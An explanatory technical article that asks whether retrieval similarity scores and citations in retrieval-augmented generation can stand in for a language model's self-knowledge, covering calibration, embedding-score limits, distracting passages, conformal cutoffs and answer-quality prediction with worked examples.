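# Can Retrieval Scores and Citations Stand In for a Language Model's Knowledge of Its Own Competence?

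## What do a retrieval score, a citation and a model's confidence each measure?

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue a passage word by word. It can answer factual questions because that text contained many facts. It gains no new facts after training ends, and *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists a client's files, a product catalogue and yesterday's news as obvious gaps.

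The standard remedy is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which searches a document collection for each question and adds the passages it finds to the model's prompt. The name comes from *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020), in which Lewis and colleagues connected a trained language model to a searchable external memory that engineers can replace when facts change.

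When a language model answers a question using retrieved documents, the search component scores each document, the answer may include citations that can be counted, and the model can estimate its own chance of being right. Builders often treat search scores and citation counts as signs that an answer deserves trust. Whether these can replace the model's own estimate depends first on what each of them measures.

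### From question to answer

Before anyone asks a question, the system cuts its documents into chunks, pieces short enough to search and to paste into a prompt. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) compared chunks of 80 to 140 tokens (the words and word fragments that a model processes), roughly a paragraph each. An embedding model then turns each chunk into a list of numbers called an embedding, which had 384 numbers in that study. Texts on similar subjects get similar embeddings. According to *Testing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems with Chunk Coverage* (2026), this determines much of what the system later retrieves, because chunks with similar embeddings tend to be retrieved together.

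When a question arrives, the same embedding model converts it too, and the system compares the question's list *q* with each document's list *d*. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖) = Σ qᵢdᵢ / (√Σqᵢ² × √Σdᵢ²)

The numerator multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. The denominator multiplies the lengths of the lists, and dividing by it means that only their direction counts. The result lies between −1 and 1. For example, with lists of three numbers instead of 384, a question at (2, 1, 2) and a document at (2, 2, 1) have products that add up to 8. Each list has length 3, so the cosine is 8/9, or 0.89. A document at (2, −2, 1) gets 4/9, or 0.44, and ranks lower. Many systems scale every list to length 1 in advance, so the sum of products alone gives the cosine. "Embedding distance" is usually 1 minus the cosine.

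BM25, an older method that needs no embeddings, scores a document by which of the question's words it contains, giving rare words more weight and correcting for the document's length. A reranker is a second, slower model that reorders the best candidates, usually after processing the question and each document together. Many systems store both a word index and an embedding index because, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, word matching catches exact strings such as identifiers and numbers, while embeddings catch paraphrases.

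Neither a cosine nor a BM25 score is a probability. BM25 has no fixed upper limit, and a cosine of 0.80 means that the angle between two vectors is about 37 degrees, not that a text is 80% relevant.

The system then builds the prompt. In *Query-Adaptive Semantic Chunking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), the software joined the five best chunks in document order and sent them to the model GPT-5 with the question and the instruction "Based on the following context, answer the question." The prompt template left out the retrieval scores, so GPT-5 had no information about how well each chunk had matched. Some prompts also include an instruction to add a citation after each claim, and the model generates these citations as text along with the rest of the answer.

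In newer "agentic" systems, the model decides whether to search, what to search for and when to stop, but Tang and colleagues note that the stages stay the same.

### One question and five claims

"The system found a good source" can mean at least five things, and some can easily be true when others are false. One example is the question "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?" It comes from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions that Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) built at OpenAI to test whether models "know what they know", as described in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*. The IEEE is a professional body for engineers, and the award honours work on neural networks, fuzzy systems and related methods of computing. The answer is Michio Sugeno, whom the IEEE's awards booklet (IEEE, 2010) lists for his work on fuzzy sets.

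Suppose the search misses this page and instead returns the one from the next year, IEEE (2011), which lists Hans-Paul Schwefel, a pioneer of evolutionary computation, as winner of the same award. The model then answers "Hans-Paul Schwefel" and cites that page.

A retrieval score measures whether a document is on the subject of the question. This document clearly is. It concerns the same award, comes from the same publisher in the same format, and contains every distinctive word of the question except the year, so a high score would not be surprising.

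The retrieval score does not measure whether the document contains an answer. This page names the 2011 winner, which doesn't establish who won in 2010, so it doesn't contain the answer. It is a distracting passage, meaning one that lacks the answer but leads the model to give one. The 2010 page has sufficient context, a term that *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced for text from which a reader can derive a plausible answer, true or not. Telling the two pages apart requires comparing the year in the question with the year on the page. A good reranker may do that, but one that merely repeats the first measurement will not help much. In the systems-level study, a second ordering by cosine similarity changed little, and one reason the study gives is that the two signals were so closely related.

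A statement is grounded when the source cited for it supports it. The 2011 page supports "Schwefel won in 2011" but not "Schwefel won in 2010". A citation is only a claim of support, and counting citations doesn't check that claim. Citation coverage, the share of an answer's factual statements that carry a citation, is therefore 100% for this wrong answer. A model can also cite the correct page for the wrong winner. The IEEE sets its awards in two columns, and in the plain text of the 2010 page the headings for the Rosenblatt and Sarnoff awards come first, with both winners, Michio Sugeno and Mark Rodwell, further down, so a model may pair them wrongly. Citation faithfulness is whether the model relied on the page or attached it to something it would have written anyway.

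Whether an answer is true is a separate question from whether its cited source supports it. An answer copied from the 2010 booklet would be grounded but false if the booklet had contained a misprint. If the model had answered "Michio Sugeno" while citing the 2011 page, the answer would have been true but ungrounded. Only a comparison with independent evidence can establish whether an answer is true, and that evidence can also contain errors. Wei and colleagues estimated that around 3% of the items in their benchmark were faulty, even after two trainers had agreed on every answer and a third had checked a sample of 1,000.

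The remaining claim is about whether the model would have known the answer without the document. To test this, one asks the model the question without the document, which produces a closed-book answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the technical report on a Chinese reasoning model, prints a closed-book answer to this same question to illustrate how graders handle SimpleQA. An unnamed model, given only the question, replies that the winner was Jürgen Schmidhuber, honoured for his work on long short-term memory networks. The reply is fluent and specific, but wrong. Another model might well recall the correct answer, Sugeno. The retrieval score of the 2011 page is the same for both models, because the calculation uses only the question and the document.

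| Claim | "Schwefel", citing the 2011 page | "Sugeno", citing the 2010 page | What bears on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The document is on the subject | Yes | Yes | Retrieval score |
| It contains an answer | No | Yes | A judgement of the text by a person or a second model; some rerankers |
| The answer follows from it | No | Yes | A check of the citation against the source |
| The answer is true | No | Yes | Independent evidence; the model's confidence in its answer, as a forecast |
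| The model would have known it without the document | Depends on the model | Depends on the model | A closed-book trial; self-knowledge, as a forecast |

### Self-knowledge as a forecast

In philosophy, self-knowledge means a person's understanding of their own experiences, thoughts, beliefs and desires. *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (2024) gives this definition, then the narrower one used in research on language models, where self-knowledge means a model's ability to recognise what it does and doesn't know.

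Measurement needs a still narrower definition. A signal counts as self-knowledge to the extent that it predicts how the model's closed-book answer to a question will be graded. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) called this quantity P(IK), the probability that "I know". They trained models at Anthropic to predict it from the question alone, before answering. The target is the fraction of the model's sampled answers that are correct. If a model answers the Rosenblatt question twenty times from memory and gives the correct name, Sugeno, seven times, its true P(IK) is 0.35.

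Kadavath and colleagues distinguish P(IK), the probability that the model knows the answer to a question, from P(True), the probability that a proposed answer is correct. P(True) is a judgement about the world, such as whether Schmidhuber won a particular award, while P(IK) is meant to be a judgement about the model. They acknowledge in a footnote that a model might only learn how hard a question is in general.

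The phrase "model self-knowledge" owes much to *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Yin, Sun and colleagues, 2023), which tested whether models recognize questions that have no definite answer. It mixed 1,032 of these, such as whether humans are alone in the universe, with 2,337 answerable questions, and scored models on whether they expressed uncertainty about the right group. On an F1 scale, which balances missed cases against false alarms, GPT-4 reached 75.47% and two human volunteers averaged 84.93%. The Rosenblatt question has an answer, though, so a model that replies "Schmidhuber" with complete confidence behaves correctly by this test. Yin and colleagues thought models plausibly had the knowledge to answer the second group, since Wikipedia covers those questions, but GPT-4 got only 42.64% of them right, so a model can evidently recognize that a question has an answer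 without knowing what it is.

In *Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?*, Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk and colleagues (2025) use Yin and colleagues' definition of self-knowledge but test the closed-book version. They have the model answer without any outside text and measure how well a score predicts whether the reply includes the reference answer. From here on, a model has "self-knowledge" if a number taken from it predicts its mistakes. The term implies nothing about consciousness or inner experience.

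To measure a model's confidence, researchers can ask it for a percentage, or ask it the same question many times and count how often the most common answer appears. If they have access to the model's word probabilities, they can compute answer perplexity, which is low when the model assigned high probability to the words in its answer. They can also train a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's internal activations as input.

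### Calibration, ranking and cutoffs

A forecast can be good in two respects, and a score may have either without the other.

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and accuracy. Write *c* for the score, and let *Y* be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The score is calibrated if Pr(Y = 1 | c = p) = p for every value *p* that it takes, so that answers given 70% are right 70% of the time. The usual summary of the shortfall is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the answers into bins by score, takes the gap between accuracy and average score in each bin, and averages the gaps in proportion to the number of answers in the bin:

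ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − average score_b|

AUROC measures ranking, as the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. Halving every score would make a well-calibrated forecast poorly calibrated but would not change its AUROC, because the order of the scores stays the same.

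Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that a score can also be perfectly calibrated yet useless for telling right answers from wrong ones, as when every answer gets a score equal to the overall accuracy.

A system acts on a score by setting a cutoff. It answers questions that score above the cutoff and abstains on the rest, for example by replying "I don't know". The answer rate, which papers often call "coverage", is the share of questions it answers. Answer rates differ a great deal between models even without an explicit cutoff. When Wei and colleagues ran SimpleQA in 2024, GPT-4o declined 1% of the questions and got about 38% of the whole set right. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 35% and got fewer right overall, 28.9%, but it was correct on 44.5% of the questions it attempted.

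In an invented example, a system gives ten answers and a builder records a similarity score for each. The answers that scored 0.95, 0.93 and 0.92 are right. The one at 0.90 is wrong, and the one at 0.89 is right. The last five, at 0.87, 0.86, 0.84, 0.83 and 0.81, are wrong.

The scores rank the answers very well. Four right answers and six wrong ones make 24 pairs, and the right answer has the higher score in all but one, where it scores 0.89 against 0.90. The AUROC is therefore 23/24, or 0.96. But the scores are very poorly calibrated, averaging 0.88 when the accuracy is 0.40. Splitting the answers by score into two bins of five gives a top bin with an average score of 0.918 and an accuracy of 0.80, and a bottom bin with an average score of 0.842 and an accuracy of zero. The ECE is then 0.48. With ten bins of one answer each, it is 0.54. Lin and colleagues warn that the choice of bins can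 change which method looks best.

The effect of a cutoff on these answers depends on where it is set and how serious a mistake is. Wei and colleagues describe a scoring rule in which a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *p* points. If the chance of being right is *c*, answering earns c − p(1 − c) points on average, which is positive only when c is greater than p/(1 + p). With a penalty of 4 points, the system should answer only when it is more than 80% likely to be right.

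| Cutoff | Accepts | Rejects | Answer rate | Accuracy when answering | Points (wrong = −4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4 right, 6 wrong | Nothing | 100% | 40% | −20 |
| 0.88 | 4 right, 1 wrong | 5 wrong | 50% | 80% | 0 |
| 0.91 | 3 right | 1 right, 6 wrong | 30% | 100% | 3 |

A builder who reads the scores as probabilities will set the cutoff at 0.80, as the rule requires, and accept every answer. The scores rank the answers well enough to allow better cutoffs, but finding them requires a set of answers already marked right or wrong. The cutoff also may not carry over to a different embedding model, whose scores may bunch in another range. If the builder had given all ten answers a score of 0.40, the ECE would be zero and the AUROC 0.5, and any cutoff would accept either all of them or none.

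### Why builders reach for the retrieval score

Much of the appeal of retrieval scores is convenience. A search component scores documents in order to rank them, so a score is available whenever the system searches, with no extra computation and no access to the model's internals. Moskvoretskii and colleagues sort methods of estimating uncertainty into "white-box" ones, which need word probabilities or internal activations, and "black-box" ones, which need only the model's output. A company that rents its model from a provider may have no access to the internals. Repeated sampling needs only the output but multiplies the computation; Wei and colleagues put each question to the model 100 times. Asking the model to state its confidence as a percentage takes little computation, but they found that the models of 2024 consistently overstated theirs. Tang and colleagues, writing in late 2026, still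 call models poor judges of where their own knowledge ends. A search engine's score can look more objective than a model's estimate of its own confidence.

The case for using retrieval scores is stronger when the model knows nothing about the collection. If the collection consists of one company's private contracts, which the model has never encountered, its closed-book accuracy is close to zero on every question. A perfect self-knowledge signal would then return the same "no" each time and couldn't separate good answers from bad. The quality of each answer would depend on whether the search found the right clause, and a retrieval score at least measures something that changes from one question to the next. This argument weakens as the model brings more knowledge of its own. On a question about a public fact like the Rosenblatt Award, one model may remember Sugeno and override the wrong booklet,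 while another copies Schwefel from it. The retrieval score is the same in both cases.

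## Does a high similarity score mean that the retrieved text contains the answer?

The case for relying on retrieval scores assumes that a high score means the search found a passage with the answer. One reason to doubt this is how engineers train embedding models, and several more come from experiments with passages that lack the answer.

### How training shapes the score

An embedding model for search usually starts as a language model, which engineers train further on questions paired with passages that answer them. The training program also supplies wrong passages for each question, often those paired with other questions in the same batch. Contrastive learning adjusts the model so that the question's embedding is closer to the embedding of the right passage than to those of the wrong ones.

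The usual training objective has the name InfoNCE. For a question *q*, a right passage *d⁺* and a set *D* of candidates that includes it, training reduces this quantity:

loss = −log [ exp(cos(q, d⁺)/τ) / Σ_{d in D} exp(cos(q, d)/τ) ]

The temperature τ sets how much a small difference in cosine matters. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (Weller, Boratko and colleagues, 2025) uses a version that allows several correct passages.

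The fraction compares passages for one question only. Suppose the right passage scores 0.85 and two wrong ones score 0.80 and 0.78. With τ = 0.01, the fraction is about 0.99 and the loss is close to zero. If the scores were 0.45, 0.40 and 0.38, the fraction and the loss would be the same, because only the gaps between scores matter. Using one network for all questions probably keeps score levels from becoming completely unrelated across questions, but nothing in the loss makes 0.80 mean the same thing for two different questions.

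The fraction is a share among candidates chosen to include a correct passage, although it looks like a probability. In a real search, there may be no document in the collection that contains the answer, and one of them will still rank first.

Training at a low temperature also does little to lower the scores of irrelevant passages once they are 0.05 below that of a relevant one. BAAI, a Beijing research institute, makes the embedding model *bge-large-en-v1.5*, which has had more than 11 million downloads in a month. Its developers explain in the documentation that a temperature of 0.01 had put their models' scores roughly between 0.6 and 1, so a score above 0.5 did not indicate similarity. Version 1.5 eases the problem, but they still advise users to rely on the order of the scores and to choose any cutoff from the distribution on their own data.

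Scores from another model, *e5 large*, fall between 0.7 and 1.0 for the same reason, according to its documentation. On the model-sharing site Hugging Face, a user started a discussion titled *cosine similarity very high for any pair of sentences*. In the user's examples, "armadillo" and "read" scored 0.79, and the meaningless string "ajkshdk" scored 0.82 against "here". The reply was that a model is good as long as relevant pairs score higher than irrelevant ones, however small the difference. That is a fair defence of the model as a ranking tool, but it doesn't help a builder decide whether 0.82 is high enough.

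Rossi, Yang and colleagues (2024) report in *Relevance Filtering for Embedding-based Retrieval* that a cutoff on raw cosine similarity was often not enough to remove irrelevant results at the retailer Walmart. They first convert the scores with a function that depends on the question, then apply one cutoff to all questions.

### Limits of cosine similarity and of fixed-size embeddings

In some models, training doesn't determine the cosine similarity. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus studied linear models of the kind that recommend films to users in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (2024). Such a model gives each user and each film a list of numbers. It predicts the user's interest in a film from the dot product of their lists, which is found by multiplying matching entries and adding the results.

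Suppose a model represents a user as the vector (3, 1) and two items as (1, 1) and (1, −1). The user's dot products with the items are 4 and 2, and the cosine between the two items is 0. Multiplying the first entry of every item by 3 and dividing the first entry of every user by 3 changes the user to (1, 1) and the items to (3, 1) and (3, −1). The dot products are still 4 and 2, so the model's predictions are unchanged, but the cosine between the items is now 0.8.

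Steck and colleagues proved that under one common training objective all such rescalings are equally good solutions, so the cosines are arbitrary. One of these rescalings gives every pair of different items a cosine of zero. Another common objective, which penalises large user and item embeddings separately, produces a unique set of cosines, but they leave open whether these are the best measure of meaning.

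The proof covers linear models trained on dot products. Steck and colleagues expect similar or worse problems in deep networks but do not demonstrate them. They suggest training on the cosine itself as one remedy. The InfoNCE loss above does this, and according to Weller and colleagues, nearly all leading retrieval models scale their embeddings to length 1. Arbitrary rescaling is therefore probably a smaller problem for text search than the fact that scores are not comparable across questions.

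Embeddings of a fixed length have a different limit, which concerns the sets of documents that a search can return. Weller and colleagues consider a collection of *n* documents and ask for an embedding in which every possible set of *k* documents is the top *k* for some question. They also require a gap of at least 2γ between the lowest score inside the set and the highest score outside it. Two different sets then need question embeddings at least 2γ apart. Balls of radius γ around these points do not overlap, and all of them fit inside one ball of radius 1 + γ. Comparing the volumes in *d* dimensions gives

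C(n, k) ≤ (1 + 1/γ)^d, and therefore d ≥ ln C(n, k) / ln(1 + 1/γ)

where C(n, k) is the number of possible sets. For a million documents and a gap of 0.2, the embedding needs at least 52 numbers when k = 10, 425 when k = 100 and 3,296 when k = 1,000. Web-scale search mostly uses fewer than 1,000. For k = 1 the formula gives only 6, so the limit hardly matters for a question that a single page answers, such as the one about the Rosenblatt Award. It matters when a question needs a particular combination of documents.

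In practice, embeddings need more dimensions than these minimums. When Weller and colleagues let an optimiser place the embeddings freely using the test answers, 100 documents with k = 2 needed more than 18 dimensions, while the formula gives 4.

Weller and colleagues also built a test called LIMIT from 50,000 short descriptions of what people like, with 1,000 questions such as "who likes apples?" that each have two correct documents. Leading embedding models of 2025 struggled to get even 20% of the correct documents into their top 100. In a version with only 46 documents, the best embedding model ranked fewer than 60% of the correct documents in its top two. The size of the embeddings can't explain that failure, because the optimiser solved the small version with 12 numbers per document. They suspect other weaknesses in the models.

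The alternatives also have weaknesses. BM25 came close to a perfect score on LIMIT, but its score on the small version fell by nearly 90% when synonyms replaced the original words. The language model Gemini 2.5 Pro answered all 1,000 questions correctly when it received all 46 documents at once. In a large collection, though, a reranker receives only the documents that the first search returned. If that search missed one of two necessary documents, the other can still have an excellent score.

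### What raises a passage's score

In *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) tested whether the presence of an answer raises the score. They took 250 questions, each answered by one sentence in a Wikipedia article. In one experiment, they compared a document that opened with this sentence to a copy that opened instead with another sentence about the same subject. Most of the embedding models gave the document with the answer a higher score on average. Contriever, which was trained on pieces of the same text without any labelled questions, gave the copy without the answer a higher average score.

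In most models, a document scored higher if it contained the answer, but other features often had a larger effect. Scores also rose when the document was short, when the relevant sentence came early, when a name was spelled exactly as in the question, and when that name appeared repeatedly.

Fayyaz and colleagues then paired documents that had several of these features but no answer with documents that contained the answer. For the question "Who is the publisher of Assassin's Creed Unity?", one document repeats the name of the game and adds that it received mixed reviews. The other names the publisher, Ubisoft, in the middle of sentences about a town in Nigeria. Across 250 such pairs, the eight retrieval models scored the document with the answer higher in only 0.4% to 8.0% of cases. The pairs were designed to produce this error, so these figures are not failure rates for ordinary searches.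 They do show that passages without the answer can consistently score higher than passages with it.

The score can also depend on facts that the embedding model absorbed during training. *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models* (Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg, 2026) measured which of two answers each embedding model rated more probable before any search, then compared the scores of passages containing them. For a question about the citizenship of Mukul Roy, an Indian politician, the sentence "Mukul Roy has citizenship in Bulgaria" is false but addresses the question, while "Mukul Roy died in India" contains the expected country but does not state his citizenship. In pairs like this, eight retrieval models scored the sentence with the expected answer higher in 37% to 65% of cases, even though it didn't address the question. The highest rate was for Qwen3-Embedding-8B, the largest model tested,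 and it rose to 75% in the half of the examples where that model favoured the expected answer most strongly.

Avigad and colleagues used sentences built from templates and kept only the cases where the embedding model already favoured the expected answer, so the rates do not apply to searches in general. They acknowledge that the bias can help when the expected answer is right, although retrieval is least necessary then. When a fact has changed, the bias can favour an outdated passage. A retrieval score may therefore partly reflect what the embedding model knows, rather than what the model writing the answer knows.

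### Distracting passages

A passage without the answer is harmless if the model recognises that the answer is missing. Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, measure how often this fails. They give a model a question and one irrelevant passage, with the instruction to answer from the passage or, if it contains no answer, to output "NO-RESPONSE". The distracting effect of passage *p* for question *q* is the probability that the model does not abstain:

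DE_q(p) = 1 − Pr(NO-RESPONSE | q, p)

They call a passage a hard distractor if this value is above 0.8 and a weak one if it is below 0.2. For Llama-3.1-8B, 72% of the values fell into one of these two ranges.

The measure can overstate distraction, because a model may ignore the instruction and answer from memory, which counts as distraction even if the passage had no effect on the answer. Amiraz and colleagues reply that this would affect all passages for the same question about equally, so the measure can still rank them. But the thresholds of 0.8 and 0.2 apply across questions, so this reply doesn't justify them. Better evidence for the thresholds comes from a second experiment, in which the researchers added a distractor to a prompt that already contained the correct passage. They took the questions from Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, and averaged the results over both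 orders of the two passages.

| Model | Accuracy with correct passage only | With a weak distractor | With a hard distractor | Loss from hard distractor (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 82.6% | 79.4% | 71.5% | 11.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.6% | 80.1% | 73.9% | 6.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.1% | 80.1% | 75.2% | 5.9 |
| Falcon-3-3B | 78.5% | 74.1% | 67.1% | 11.4 |
| Falcon-3-7B | 84.1% | 81.5% | 73.3% | 10.8 |
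| Qwen-2.5-3B | 80.9% | 75.5% | 69.4% | 11.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 82.4% | 80.4% | 73.7% | 8.7 |

The seven models lost roughly 6 to 11 points when the prompt included hard distractors, even though it always contained the answer. The largest model lost the least, but only slightly less than one with about a ninth of its parameters. All are open models from 2024, and the strongest models of 2026 may well resist distraction better.

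One question asks which film featured the song "On the Road Again", and the correct passage names *Honeysuckle Rose*. The distractor states that many people wrongly believe the song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*, and Falcon-3-3B gave that film as its answer. The distracting effect of this passage was 1.00 for Falcon-3-3B and 0.04 for Llama-3.3-70B. Amiraz and colleagues found that models largely agree on which passages are more distracting, and they conclude that the effect depends mostly on the passage. But as this case illustrates, models can agree on the order and still differ greatly in how often they are misled.

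Irrelevant passages that ranked higher in the search results also distracted models more on average. Adding a reranker increased this effect in the top five positions. Amiraz and colleagues connect this to earlier evidence that irrelevant passages from stronger retrievers mislead models more. Their explanation is that an irrelevant passage that gets past both the search and the reranker closely resembles an answer.

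This finding applies only to the wrong passages that are still retrieved. A stronger retriever also finds the right passage more often and may improve the answers overall. But when a passage lacks the answer, its high rank is a warning rather than a reason for trust.

Training can reduce the damage from distractors. Amiraz and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on prompts with hard distractors, and it answered 49.7% of the questions in one test set correctly, compared with 42.1% when it was trained on ordinary search results instead.

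### A cutoff for tax documents

Cutoffs are still useful for deciding when the system should abstain. If even the best passage scores unusually low for a given embedding model and collection, the search has probably found nothing on the subject.

*Citation-Enforced RAG for Fiscal Document Intelligence* (Shanivendra, 2026) describes such a system, built for 298 public tax documents from the US federal government, California and New York. It embeds text with bge-large-en-v1.5 and abstains when the cosine similarity between the question and the best chunk is below a preset cutoff. For most answerable questions, the best chunk scored above 0.55. Lower scores occurred mainly with ambiguous questions, topics missing from the collection, and questions that required combining rules from several jurisdictions. In human review, "abstention accuracy" was 88%.

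The evidence comes from 55 questions that Shanivendra wrote by hand, so a single question can move a percentage by two points or more. The 0.55 figure measures how closely a question matched its best chunk, but only for questions with an answer in the collection. A cutoff's usefulness depends just as much on how many unanswerable questions also score above it. The 88% doesn't settle this, because Shanivendra defines it both as the share of abstentions that were appropriate and as how often the system abstained when the information was missing. The remaining 12% could therefore be needless abstentions or unsupported answers.

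A cutoff of 0.55 would accept nearly everything with another embedding model, such as E5 or an early BAAI model. *ScoreShield* (2026), a study of privacy in similarity search, uses a cutoff of 0.35 for a different set-up.

The cutoff may not work for a new collection even if the embedding model stays the same. Fayyaz and colleagues found that scores fall as documents get longer, so a change in chunk length could shift all the scores. Some collections also contain many near-copies. In one with tax instructions for several years, last year's income threshold would probably score very high for a question about this year's. A builder would need to choose the cutoff again using questions about the new collection, including some it can't answer.

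### Setting a cutoff by conformal prediction

Geissler, Carella and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Dependable Retrieval-Augmented Generation Using Factual Confidence Prediction*, chose a cutoff systematically using conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses labelled examples to set a cutoff with a known error rate. They applied it to BM25 scores, but the steps would be the same for cosine similarity.

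1. They collect questions with reference answers and a record of the document that each answer comes from. The search returns ten chunks per question, and they rescale all the scores to run from 0 to 1.
2. They label each chunk as correct or incorrect. In twelve of their thirteen datasets, a chunk is correct if it comes from the right document. In Natural Questions, where documents are long, its wording must also overlap with the reference answer more than 99% of chunks from wrong documents do.
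3. They choose an error rate α, here 10%, and sort the scores of the *n* correct chunks from highest to lowest. The cutoff is the score at position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 correct chunks, it is the 90th highest score.
4. For each new question, they discard the chunks below the cutoff and give the rest to the model.

The method assumes exchangeability, which here means that a new correct chunk is like one more random draw from the same pool as the labelled ones. It is then equally likely to take any of the 100 positions in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of reaching the cutoff. In general,

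1 − α ≤ Pr(score ≥ cutoff | chunk is correct) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1)

This guarantees that the filter keeps most correct chunks, but not that most of the chunks it keeps are correct. Geissler and colleagues write the formula as the probability that a chunk above the cutoff is correct, but the calibration cannot support that reading because it doesn't use the scores of incorrect chunks. Suppose a search returns 100 correct chunks and 900 incorrect ones, and the cutoff keeps 90 of the correct ones and 450 of the incorrect ones. The guarantee holds, but only one in six of the 540 remaining chunks is correct. In most of the datasets, "correct" also means only that the chunk comes from the right document, and the answer may be on a different page of that document.

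Geissler and colleagues tested the effect on Llama-3-8B's answers, using GPT-3.5 to judge their consistency. Consistency rose most on ExpertQA, from 53.0% to 59.5%, and by 4 to 6 points on four other datasets. It barely changed on Natural Questions. It fell by 9 points on an electronics-manual dataset, and by 10 and 16 points on FinQA and TAT-QA, two sets of financial questions.

Some of the gains may be noise. On CUAD, a set of legal contracts, the filter kept all ten chunks for about 95% of the calibration questions and none for the others. If it behaved similarly on the test questions, it changed the prompt for only about 5% of them, which could hardly produce the reported rise of 5.5 points.

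The losses have a clearer cause, which is that only chunks in the top ten search results can enter the calibration. When BM25 misses the correct chunks for many questions, the labelled pool contains only those that were easy to find, so it no longer represents the correct chunks for new questions. With α at 10%, about 90% of questions should have at least one chunk above the cutoff. The share was 76% on FinQA and 61% on TAT-QA, so the filter removed every retrieved chunk for nearly four in ten TAT-QA questions.

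A better search does not necessarily restore the guarantee. When Geissler and colleagues added a reranker on Natural Questions, the share of questions with an accepted chunk rose above the expected level. Correct chunks had displaced incorrect ones from the top ten, so the sample was unrepresentative in the opposite direction. They recommend computing this share on labelled questions before relying on a cutoff. In their tests, the share was below 83% on all three datasets where filtering did serious harm and at least 89% on the other ten.

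## How well do retrieval scores predict whether the answer is correct?

Retrieval scores may predict correct answers better than chance, even though a passage without the answer can score higher than one that contains it. Researchers test this by comparing the scores with the quality of the answers over thousands of ordinary questions. They borrow most of their methods from search engineering, which faced a similar problem long before language models wrote the answers.

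### Query performance prediction

Query performance prediction (QPP) means estimating how well a search worked when nobody has judged the results. Engineers have used it to decide when to add words to a query and which search system should handle it (Arabzadeh, Drozdov and colleagues, 2026, *Can QPP Choose the Right Query Variant?*). Some predictors, such as the average rarity of the query's words, need only the query. Others also use the search results, including the retrieval scores.

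The simplest of these is the score of the top passage. Another, normalised query commitment (NQC), measures the spread of the scores. For the top *k* scores s₁ to s_k, with mean μ,

NQC = (1 / s_C) × √( Σ (sᵢ − μ)² / k )

where s_C is a baseline score for the whole collection. The reasoning is that if a few passages stand well above the rest, the search has probably found something specific.

Two invented searches show how these predictors can disagree. Each returns five passages, and the baseline is 0.40. The first gives scores of 0.80, 0.60, 0.55, 0.53 and 0.52, with an NQC of 0.26. The second gives 0.82, 0.81, 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78, with an NQC of 0.04. The second search has the higher top score, but the first has a far wider spread. A flat list like the second may mean that the collection has only loosely related text. It could also come from near-copies, such as the IEEE's award booklets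 for successive years, one of which contains the answer.

Other predictors use the embeddings themselves. Dense-QPP treats the question and its top passages as points in space and computes the volume of the smallest box that holds them all. A small box means the passages lie close to the question and to each other. A-Pair-Ratio compares how similar the first five of the top 100 passages are to one another with how similar the last five are to one another.

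Researchers usually judge such predictors by Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, which compares two orderings of the same questions, one by the predictor and one by the actual result. It is 1 if the orderings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. In ordinary search, where the aim is to forecast the quality of a ranking, ρ can exceed 0.5, according to Tian, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Am I on the Right Track?*

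### From search quality to answer quality

In *Predicting Retrieval Utility and Answer Quality in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Tian, Ganguly and Macdonald (2026) tested whether the same predictors can forecast the quality of a language model's answer. They used the 3,610 test questions of Natural Questions and a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. Llama-3-8B, a small open model from 2024, received the top two passages and had to answer within five words. They measured quality by F1, here the word overlap between the answer and the reference answer, from 0 for none to 1 for a perfect match.

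They repeated the test with three search methods. The average F1 was 0.33 with BM25, 0.40 when MonoT5, a reranker, reordered BM25's top 100 passages, and 0.48 with the embedding model E5. The table gives each predictor's rank correlation with F1. For answer perplexity, the sign is reversed so that a higher value means a more confident model.

| Predictor | BM25 | BM25 + MonoT5 | E5 |
|---|---|---|---|
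| Top score | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Spread of scores (NQC) | 0.06 | −0.13 | 0.12 |
| Density of embeddings (Dense-QPP) | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| A-Pair-Ratio | 0.14 | −0.05 | 0.25 |
| BERT-QPP | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| All five combined | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| Answer perplexity alone | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| All five and answer perplexity | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.39 |

The top retrieval score predicts correctness only weakly, but better than chance. Its correlation with correctness was at least 0.16 with every search method, while chance alone would rarely produce a correlation beyond about 0.03 in either direction with 3,610 questions.

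A rough conversion to AUROC makes the size of the effect easier to judge. If every answer were either right or wrong, and half were right, the AUROC would be 0.5 + ρ/√3. The top score would then have an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.64, and the five predictors together would have 0.64 to 0.67. These figures are approximate because F1 also gives partial credit.

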